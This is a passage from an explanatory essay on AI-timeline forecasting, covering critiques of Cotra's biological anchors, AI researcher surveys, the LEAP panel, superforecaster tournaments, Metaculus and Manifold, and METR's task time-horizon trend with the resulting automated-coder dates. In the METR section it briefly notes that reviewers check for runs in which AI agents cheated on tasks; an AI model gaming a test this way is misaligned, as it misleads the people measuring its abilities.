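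But researchers also had to invent better ways to train and arrange the layers, and nobody in 1964 could have said how much computing the idea would need. Cheap hardware made it easier to find algorithms that work by letting researchers test more of them, but it didn't determine when they would find one. Cotra's model handles this better than the earlier forecasts because it has a separate term for algorithms, although it treats their improvement as a smooth trend.

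### Is the brain the right yardstick?

Estimates of the brain's computing power depend on how much of its biology is thought to matter. Dettmers (2015) compared the processing inside neurons with the artificial networks used to recognise images, and estimated about 10²¹ operations a second. This is ten million times Moravec's figure, and Dettmers concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely. If computing power doubled every two and a half years, it would take about 58 years to grow by that factor.

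Moravec's figure, however, is for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons. Such programs may need far less computation than simulating the neurons themselves, just as a pocket calculator does long division without imitating a brain. Present AI systems support this reply, since they write and program competently on hardware with much less computing power than Dettmers's estimate for the brain.

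Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI earlier than Cotra did, attacked the comparison in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. Evolution is a blind search, and engineers who understand what they are doing might need far less computation than any biological anchor implies.

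Defenders of the report answered that Cotra never assumed AI would have to copy the brain or repeat evolution. They see the anchors as estimates of how much computation would probably be enough if researchers found nothing cleverer, so the resulting dates are closer to a cautious upper limit than to a best guess. This reply works well for the evolution anchor but is less convincing for the report as a whole, because Cotra also published a median, which readers naturally took as her best guess. Yudkowsky's general point about cleverer methods has also held up better than the rate of algorithmic progress Cotra assumed.

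### The weights

Cotra's weights, including 30% for medium horizons and 10% for evolution, are judgements rather than experimental results. David Roodman, who also modelled the growth of gross world product, reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020. His main criticism, quoted in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was of its "ecumenical" approach of combining several competing hypotheses. The anchors can't all be right, and the median of a weighted mixture may be a level of computation that few people would have chosen directly.

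Defenders of the weights usually argue that leaving them out would only hide the judgement, since a forecaster who chose one anchor would in effect give it a weight of 100%. Cotra's model also lets readers enter their own weights and see how the forecast changes.

In the simplified case, a requirement of 10³² FLOP, which is within the short-horizon range, is met in about 2037, and the evolution anchor's requirement of 10⁴¹ FLOP is met in 2070. If algorithms improve at the faster rate, those dates become 2029 and 2042. The choice of anchor matters much less in that case, and even the most demanding one gives a date before 2050. But meeting the evolution anchor's requirement by 2042 would require algorithms to become billions of times more efficient than in 2020, far beyond the limits Cotra set. The 2042 date is therefore much less credible than the 2029 one, which requires an improvement of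 about 15,000-fold.

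## Surveys, expert panels and prediction markets

Cotra chose the weights in her model herself, whereas a survey collects the judgements of hundreds or thousands of people, usually without much of their reasoning. News reports then give a single year in which "AI researchers expect" human-level AI. That year depends on several choices made by the survey's designers, some of which have shifted it by decades.

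### How a survey produces a date

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading venues. To keep the questionnaire short, the team asked each person only some of the questions, so 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 gave dates for full automation of labour. Both groups had to estimate when the technology would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The HLMI group also had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption".

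Every respondent gave three points on a probability curve. Half of them received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each.

Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, in which the probability density *t* years from now is proportional to:

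*t*^(*k* − 1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*)

*k* sets the shape of the curve, and *θ* stretches or compresses it in time. Adding up the density from now until a given year gives that person's probability that HLMI will exist by then. The fitted curve usually only approximates the three answers because it has just two adjustable numbers.

The last step was to average everyone's probabilities for each year. The average reached 50% in 2047, which became the headline date. An average can reach 50% without half the researchers expecting HLMI by that year. If three people give probabilities of 90%, 40% and 20% for some year, the average is 50%, although two of the three think HLMI will probably not exist by then.

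Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, drew one curve from the median *k* and median *θ* of the individual curves instead of averaging them. This reduces the influence of extreme answers. In their own 2019 survey, it barely changed the median date but made the curve steeper. For a 2016 survey by Grace and others, the median date is 2061 with averaging and 2058 with the newer method. The choice of method therefore affects the median less than the estimated chance of HLMI in the next few years or the next century. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and aggregating the curves both involve judgement calls that a headline date doesn't show.

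A gamma curve also eventually rises to 100%, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never exist. Müller and Bostrom let people answer "never" in their survey, and about one in six did so when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely.

### Fifty years of medians

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published one of the earliest surveys in 1973. He asked 67 computer scientists to choose among a few periods, the longest being "more than 50 years". The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers trying to build general intelligence. Two years later Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected 35 answers at a conference on machine intelligence.

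The table gives the date by which the estimated chance of the event reaches 50% in each survey, except for Michie's, where it gives the middle answer.

| Survey | Event | Answers | Response rate | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | Adult human-level machine | 67 | Unknown | 2022 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | Machine passes a Turing test | 21 | Unknown | 2040 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 35 | 41% | 2050 |
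| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | 170 | 31% | 2040 |
| Grace and others, 2016 | HLMI | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Machines beat the median paid human at over 90% of economic tasks | 296 usable | 20% | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | HLMI | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | HLMI | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

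Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys when they wrote. Most of the dates fell between 2035 and 2050, but in surveys from 2016 onwards most fell between 2040 and 2070. The later surveys may have produced later dates partly because they used a harder definition, but who answered probably mattered more. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the same kind of researcher as the 2016 survey, used an easier definition and got almost the same date.

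Müller and Bostrom's results also suggest that forecasts depend on who is asked. The median was 2040 among attendees at AGI conferences, 2048 among people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both members of a Greek AI association and a sample of the most-cited AI researchers. The combined median was also 2040, and the 72 respondents from the AGI conferences supplied more than two-fifths of the answers. People who choose to attend such a conference are more likely than most researchers to think AGI is close.

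Surveying everyone who publishes at the main conferences removes that bias, but most of those people don't reply. Zhang and colleagues compared those who answered with those who didn't. Respondents had slightly less-cited work and more often had university jobs, but the differences were not alarming. Grace and colleagues found that most groups replied at similar rates. These checks cover jobs, citations and places of study, but they can't show whether people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to answer a survey about it. In 2023, 85% of researchers didn't reply, so even a modest tendency like that could move the median by years.

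Forecasts also vary with where researchers studied. In the 2019 survey, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asian universities gave timelines 49% shorter than those with North American degrees, and the difference was in the same direction in all three surveys by Grace and others. Nobody has a good explanation for this, but it means that a change in where AI researchers come from could shift the median even if no one changed their mind.

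### From 2060 to 2047 in one year

Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI median moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. It then fell by thirteen years, to 2047, between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, and the obvious explanation is that it surprised researchers.

Grace and colleagues also widened the survey, contacting authors from two conferences in 2022 and adding four more venues in 2023. But people from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, and the questions were nearly identical. The shift was also statistically significant among people who answered in the fixed-probability format. Opinion probably did change, though not necessarily because the same individuals changed their minds.

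The only study that surveyed the same people again found that their forecasts had moved in the opposite direction. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted respondents to the 2016 survey and matched 49 of them with their earlier answers. The group's median HLMI date had moved from 2062 to 2076 in about three years. The researchers say this could easily be chance with so few people.

The revision for nearer milestones was much smaller. Of 32 specific tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. The median for full automation of labour, by contrast, moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. In proportion, this was almost the same as the thirteen-year shift for HLMI. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24 and the wait for full automation from 142 to 93,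 both slightly more than a third. Respondents seem to have shortened their timelines proportionally instead of reconsidering each event.

The average forecast in the 2023 survey has a narrower margin of error than the 2022 average because more people answered. The larger sample did not settle the disagreement among researchers, whose individual forecasts still ranged from a few years to centuries.

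Survey forecasts can go out of date quickly. In a later survey, from December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set in mathematics (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

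### The wording of the question

The two answer formats produce very different dates. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it at 2057, 34 years away. The headline date of 2047 combines both sets of answers. The researchers assigned the formats at random, so differences between the two groups can't explain the 17-year gap. The gap is larger than the whole shift in the headline date from the 2022 survey to the 2023 survey.

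Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019, when the fixed-probability format shortened timelines by 57%. This may be because people asked to name a year for 90% feel they must choose a date they can imagine, whereas people asked for a probability ten years from now can write a low number. Neither format is obviously correct. It is somewhat reassuring that even the longer 2023 figure, 34 years, was shorter than the combined figure for 2022.

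The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is bigger still. It exceeded sixty years in all three surveys by Grace and others, although machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but point to two differences in how they asked. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisturbed. Before dating full automation, respondents had to date the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and think of an existing job that would be among the last to be automated.

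The second difference seems more important. Respondents who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will have that job in mind when they estimate when all jobs will be automated. Those asked about "every task" may picture an impressive general machine and not consider the difficult cases. If so, the 2116 date reflects more careful thought about the exceptions, and 2047 is more of an overall impression. But the exercise could also have made the exceptions seem harder to automate than they are.

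The answers to the occupation questions are also hard to reconcile with the HLMI forecast. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043. Yet the HLMI question gives a 50% chance that machines will do everything better than people, including AI research, by 2047. The first figure is a median probability and the second comes from an averaged curve, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

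Grace and colleagues also estimated the date less directly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it, then extending that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, or 2042, fairly close to the HLMI date. But this isn't an independent check, because researchers who think little distance remains will produce an early date by this method too.

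### The LEAP panel

When results differ between one-off surveys, it can be unclear whether people changed their minds or different people answered. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, surveys the same people every month. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, describes a panel of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

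The institute found little sign that economists doubt AI or that industry staff believe in it, despite their reputations. When it compared the expert groups in pairs on each question, only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a significant difference, not far above the 5% that chance would produce. The disagreement is between individuals, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty.

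The panel first gave dates for AGI in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
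- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

(A footnote to the same article describes the event differently, as AI outperforming the *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, which is harder.)

Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this would happen, the median expert put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

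The institute's own heading gives 2050 as the median date without mentioning the condition. To put it back, multiply the two answers:

probability by 2050 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall median is the year in which the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. This is halfway between 50% and 75%, so if the conditional probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall median is about 2057. The superforecasters' answers imply a 40% chance by 2047.

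These results are approximate because the median of a set of products is not generally the product of the medians. Suppose one expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 10% chance of arriving by 2050. A second expert answers 30% and 50%, and a third 95% and 90%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, as in the real survey, and their product is 40%. But the experts' own probabilities for 2050 are 8%, 15% and 85.5%, so their median is 15%. The example is extreme, and the real error could go in either direction. The institute could remove the error by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

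Even allowing for this, the result is odd next to the 2023 survey. LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do physical work and may cost five times as much as a person, so in most respects it should arrive before HLMI. LEAP's experts nevertheless gave it a later date, even though they answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. One reason may be that LEAP's definition requires a commercial product and agreement about it from a majority of experts. Another may be that the panel includes many people outside AI research, although the small differences between LEAP's expert groups are evidence against this. The 2047 date is probably also somewhat too early, because the gamma curve doesn't allow for "never".

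LEAP also asked its panellists in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely importance by 2040. They used a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards rate 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

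In the 2026 round, experts on average gave a 35% chance of level 9 or 10 by 2040. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is an average and the second comes from medians. Still, some panellists apparently expect AI to matter as much as agriculture without meeting the definition of AGI.

### Forecasting what the panel will say

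The institute uses a vote of the panel as the test, so the forecasts can eventually be scored, but people are then forecasting the vote rather than the arrival of AGI itself. AGI might exist for years before most experts accept it, or a majority might accept it too early. The institute planned to run the panel only until 2028, so anyone who gives a date of 2050 also has to guess who would be voting then.

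The main published criticism concerns another LEAP question with a similar design. In LEAP's first round, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The institute reported their answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the share of panellists expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario.

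Take someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, this person expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is then:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The institute penalises the square of the error, so this person's best answer is 36%, well above their actual belief. If it penalised the absolute size of the error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Titotal concluded that nobody can be sure which question the panel answered.

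The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true and that a vote gives researchers something to score. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that asking panellists to predict their colleagues' views helps to filter out personal quirks. A stubborn panellist who would call any outcome "rapid" can still predict what the others will say. Karger also said that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. Titotal accepted that the error didn't invalidate the whole report.

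Titotal suggested asking people directly for their own probability and separately asking a question about the vote that researchers could score. This design is better because a 50% answer about the vote could mean either that the respondent gives rapid progress a 50% chance or that they expect the panel to vote at random.

A commenter on titotal's post objected that people who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option, and that the descriptions may have biased everyone towards optimism. Even in the slow scenario, AI does roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and household robots unload dishwashers. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" included anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

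The AGI question avoids the confusion over percentages because panellists gave the probability of a majority instead of the size of the vote. They were still forecasting opinion, so the 80% combines each expert's view of AI with a guess about how the other panellists will judge it. The published figures aren't enough to separate the two.

### Superforecasters against experts in 2022

The institute had used a similar idea before LEAP, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over the four months to 31 October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity. They worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and could win prizes for persuasive explanations. For questions too distant to wait for the outcome, such as those about 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

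*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the median probabilities for a question in which AGI would count as having arrived when Nick Bostrom affirmed that it existed.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only five AI experts answered, so one different answer could have substantially changed the figures in their row. Relying on Bostrom gives a clear answer for 2030, but the answer for 2100 is strange because he would be 127 by then.

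A second question was when "advanced AI" would arrive, meaning a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. Superforecasters gave a median of 2060 and experts 2046. Both groups expected these abilities before Bostrom announced AGI, which is reasonable, since a system could have all four and still be unable to do most jobs.

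Hadshar also ran Cotra's biological anchors model with the superforecasters' forecasts for computing, keeping Cotra's estimates of how much training would be necessary. The model then gave a median date of about 2080 for when someone could afford to train transformative AI, and about a 20% chance of this by 2050, compared with Cotra's own 46%.

A questionnaire after the tournament cast doubt on how firmly people held these views. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that this would happen before 2100. Any such year before 2070 is also before 2100, so the second figure can't be lower if everyone is consistent. Only one of the two questions called the event "transformative AI", and forecasters weren't rewarded for accuracy this time, but the contradiction suggests that they were partly responding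 to the label.

By 2026 the superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2047. That is about twice the chance the tournament's superforecasters had given it of arriving by 2050, in forecasts that closed a month before ChatGPT came out. The comparison is only rough because the two definitions differ, and so do many of the forecasters.

### Metaculus and Manifold

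Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines predictions from anyone who wants to make them and updates the result continuously. Its best-known AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which Barnett (2020) posted, requires one system that can do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it, using text, images and audio
- assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, with a robot body
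- answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, averaging at least 90% and scoring at least 75% in each
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

80,000 Hours criticises these criteria as both too hard and too easy. The model car makes them too hard, because robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, and a system could transform office work and science without being able to assemble one. They are too easy because they don't require a system to carry out a long project or have an original idea, so a machine could pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The Metaculus date is therefore probably more a forecast for robots than for general intelligence.

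The Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) has changed a lot. In 2020, AGI was forecast to be about fifty years away. An earlier copy of the question, with 1,499 forecasters, had a median of April 2030. The median then moved later, to October 2033 in October 2025. In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. A copy of the page from 15 March, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, has a median of September 2032.

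FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that most of the forecasters it tracked moved their AGI dates later during 2025, but that everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These forecasters read one another's work and react to the same model releases, so their agreement on the direction is not strong evidence that it is correct.

Anthony (2020) posted a separate Metaculus question for "weakly general" AI, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It drops the robot test and replaces the others with easier ones, including school mathematics, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and *Montezuma's Revenge*. In late October 2025 the median was 17 October 2027, more than five years before the median for general AI, which was then June 2033. For a third question, on the time between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence, the median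 was 32.8 months.

Adding that to October 2027 puts superintelligence in the middle of 2030, three years before the less impressive-sounding "general AI". This estimate is only approximate, because medians don't strictly add and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. The order could still be right, since a machine could excel at intellectual work while robots still struggled to assemble model cars. Anyone who quotes the Metaculus date for general AI as the starting point for superintelligence has probably misunderstood it.

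On Manifold, a prediction market, people bet play money on outcomes. A trader who thinks an event is more likely than its price implies can buy shares, which raises the price. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the Metaculus criteria but gives an expected date of 2036. Some of the difference from Metaculus may arise because an expected date is a mean, and a small chance of a very late arrival pulls the mean later than the median. Markets also work less well over such long periods, since a trader certain the price is wrong might have to wait decades to collect.

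### The chance by 2050

Comparing probabilities for a single year avoids some of the problems with conditional medians. The table also includes January 2023 figures, as reported by Hadshar, from Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI.

| Group | What has to happen | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 20.5% |
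| Tournament experts, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 45.5% |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | AI passes a hard Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts | 63% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI | Slightly over 50% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 40% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | One system passes four tests, including robotics | Over 75% |

The two superforecaster teams' figures differ by a factor of three, although both teams qualified by their record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The Samotsvety forecasters had thought much more about AI, which may have made them better informed, but they may also have taken an interest because they already expected dramatic progress. The same doubt applies to Metaculus users, who choose their own questions. Their figure is the highest in the table, although it is for what is in some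 ways the most demanding test.

### Thousands of "singularity predictions"

Popular websites often merge these sources into one very large sample. A compilation on Longterm Wiki, for example, pools more than 9,300 predictions from surveys, forecasting sites and the heads of AI companies. Such a total is easy to reach, though it sounds authoritative. The five surveys since 2012 in the table of medians had 4,334 participants, and the two main Metaculus questions had about 3,500 forecasters between them, for a total of almost 8,000.

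Those 8,000 people predicted different events. Some forecast when machines will do most jobs as well as a typical person, some when machines will do everything better and more cheaply, and others when a robot will be able to build a model car. The total also counts many people more than once, since anyone can answer both Metaculus questions and many researchers publish at the same conferences year after year. The 2,778 people counted for the 2023 survey include more than a thousand who were not asked the question about HLMI.

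The pooled median depends on which sources the compiler included. Adding another Metaculus question would move it towards 2030, and adding the answers on full automation of labour would move it towards the next century. Epoch AI, which has combined several timeline forecasts, advises taking such combined forecasts "with an extra pinch of salt" because the individual forecasts are for slightly different things.

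80,000 Hours contrasts the late dates of the tournament's superforecasters with the early ones on Metaculus, and mistakenly says that both groups used the same definition of AGI. The tournament's "advanced AI" didn't need a robot body, and Hadshar describes its criteria as weaker than those for general AI on Metaculus. Since the superforecasters gave later dates for an easier milestone, the two groups disagreed more than 80,000 Hours suggests.

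None of these events is a singularity. The closest questions in the big surveys are about what would follow HLMI. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked whether AI that did nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median answer was "even chance". But the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. By those answers, if HLMI arrived in 2047, something like superintelligence would become more likely than not well into the second half of the century, perhaps as late as the 2070s.

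## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, bases its estimates on what AI can do now instead of asking people for predictions. It measures the length of tasks AI can complete, using the time a skilled person would need, and tracks how that length grows from one model to the next. Extrapolating this trend gives some of the earliest dates in the field, usually before 2035 for AI that could do a year's programming by itself.

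### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which an AI should succeed with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps using software tools, usually finish several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours.

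METR first times people on each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as possible from the same instructions the AI gets. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates. A task must be a single piece of work, so METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

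The AI then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the 50% horizon:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When a task's length *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. *β* sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is *h*/4^(1/*β*). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply a *β* of about 0.59, which is a shallow curve. On that curve, the model would have a 22% chance of completing a 40-hour task.

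Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, METR can't fit its two ends separately. Better results on very long tasks can therefore flatten the curve and lower an AI's 80% horizon, as METR acknowledged in January 2026. This can affect the forecasts that depend on the 80% figure.

A model's chance of success varies among tasks near its 50% horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

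METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. A straight line on this scale represents exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR published its first trend in March 2025, using models released since 2019. The horizon had doubled about every seven months, and an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. By August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole period, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

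In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the new tasks, the horizon had doubled roughly every four months since 2024.

These tasks also soon became too easy to measure the newest models reliably. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra, who now works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities.

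METR therefore needed longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, because timing even one person on a task of several months would take several months.

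The update also includes work that a computer can't mark automatically, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one test in which models designed evaluations of AI for METR to use. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

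Much of the difference probably arises because developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming but hard when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. But models are also improving at work that is hard to judge. A year earlier METR rated their evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those of the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". There are too few of these tasks to estimate a doubling time.

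### From a week to a year

Suppose that the 50% horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and that a forecaster wants the date when it reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The calculation has the same form as the one for computers catching up with the brain:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(2,000/40)

The horizon has to grow fiftyfold to reach a year, which takes about 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a year in about 20 months, in mid-2028. At the original seven months per doubling, it would take about 39 months, until early 2030.

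Succeeding half the time is a low standard for a year-long project. If the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it roughly was for Opus 4.5, reaching year-long projects at 80% takes 3.3 more doublings than at 50%. The dates then become mid-2029 and early 2032.

As with the brain estimates, the starting level matters much less than the doubling time. If METR's tasks make AI look ten times more capable than it is, correcting for this makes the forecast date 12 months later at the faster rate and 23 months later at the slower one. A forecaster who accepts METR's measurements but expects the 80% horizon to reach a year only in 2050 has to believe that each doubling will take about 31 months on average, more than eight times as long as now.

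The trend may slow, because it has so far relied on fast growth in spending on AI, which can't continue at the same rate indefinitely. The extrapolation also assumes that going from week-long to year-long tasks is the same kind of step as going from hour-long to week-long ones. A year-long project may depend more on choosing what to build and on noticing months later that an early decision was wrong, and METR has hardly any evidence about how fast AI is improving at these skills.

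### A date for replacing programmers

The AI Futures Project uses trends like this one to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would keep rather than its human programmers. In its original method, the project specifies the time horizon such an AI would need, estimates the effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) required to reach it, and calculates when a company will have that much.

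Nobody knows what horizon is necessary. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his median estimate from an 80% horizon of three years to one of one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), he and Eli Lifland also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030.

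Simple exponential growth would not produce Kokotajlo's date. Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes in November 2025. Reaching 2,000 hours from there would take about 12 doublings, or 48 months at four months per doubling, which gives late 2029.

Now suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Twelve doublings then take about 29 months, and the date is spring 2028, close to his median. On this assumption, the horizon would also become infinite after 40 months, in early 2029, just as population does on a hyperbola. (The project's model is more complicated, since its growth depends on effective compute and not directly on the calendar.)

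An infinite horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, because it would mean only that the AI's chance of success stays at or above the chosen level however long the task. People manage long projects by dividing them into shorter ones, checking the results and correcting mistakes. An AI that could do this well might complete a two-year project almost as reliably as a one-year project. This is a reasonable argument for expecting the horizon's growth to speed up at some point, but it doesn't establish when, and small differences in the assumed acceleration move the forecast date by years.

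The project's August 2026 update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, calls the unknown requirement and the unknown shape of the curve "huge weaknesses" and adds two methods that don't rely on time horizons.

The authors prefer the method based on coding speed-up, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. Let *u* be the speed-up. A programmer whom AI doesn't help has a speed-up of 1, so the simplest version of the method assumes that *u* − 1, the part due to AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20 for the automated coder. Then *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19:

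waiting time = 5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. The following table changes one input at a time.

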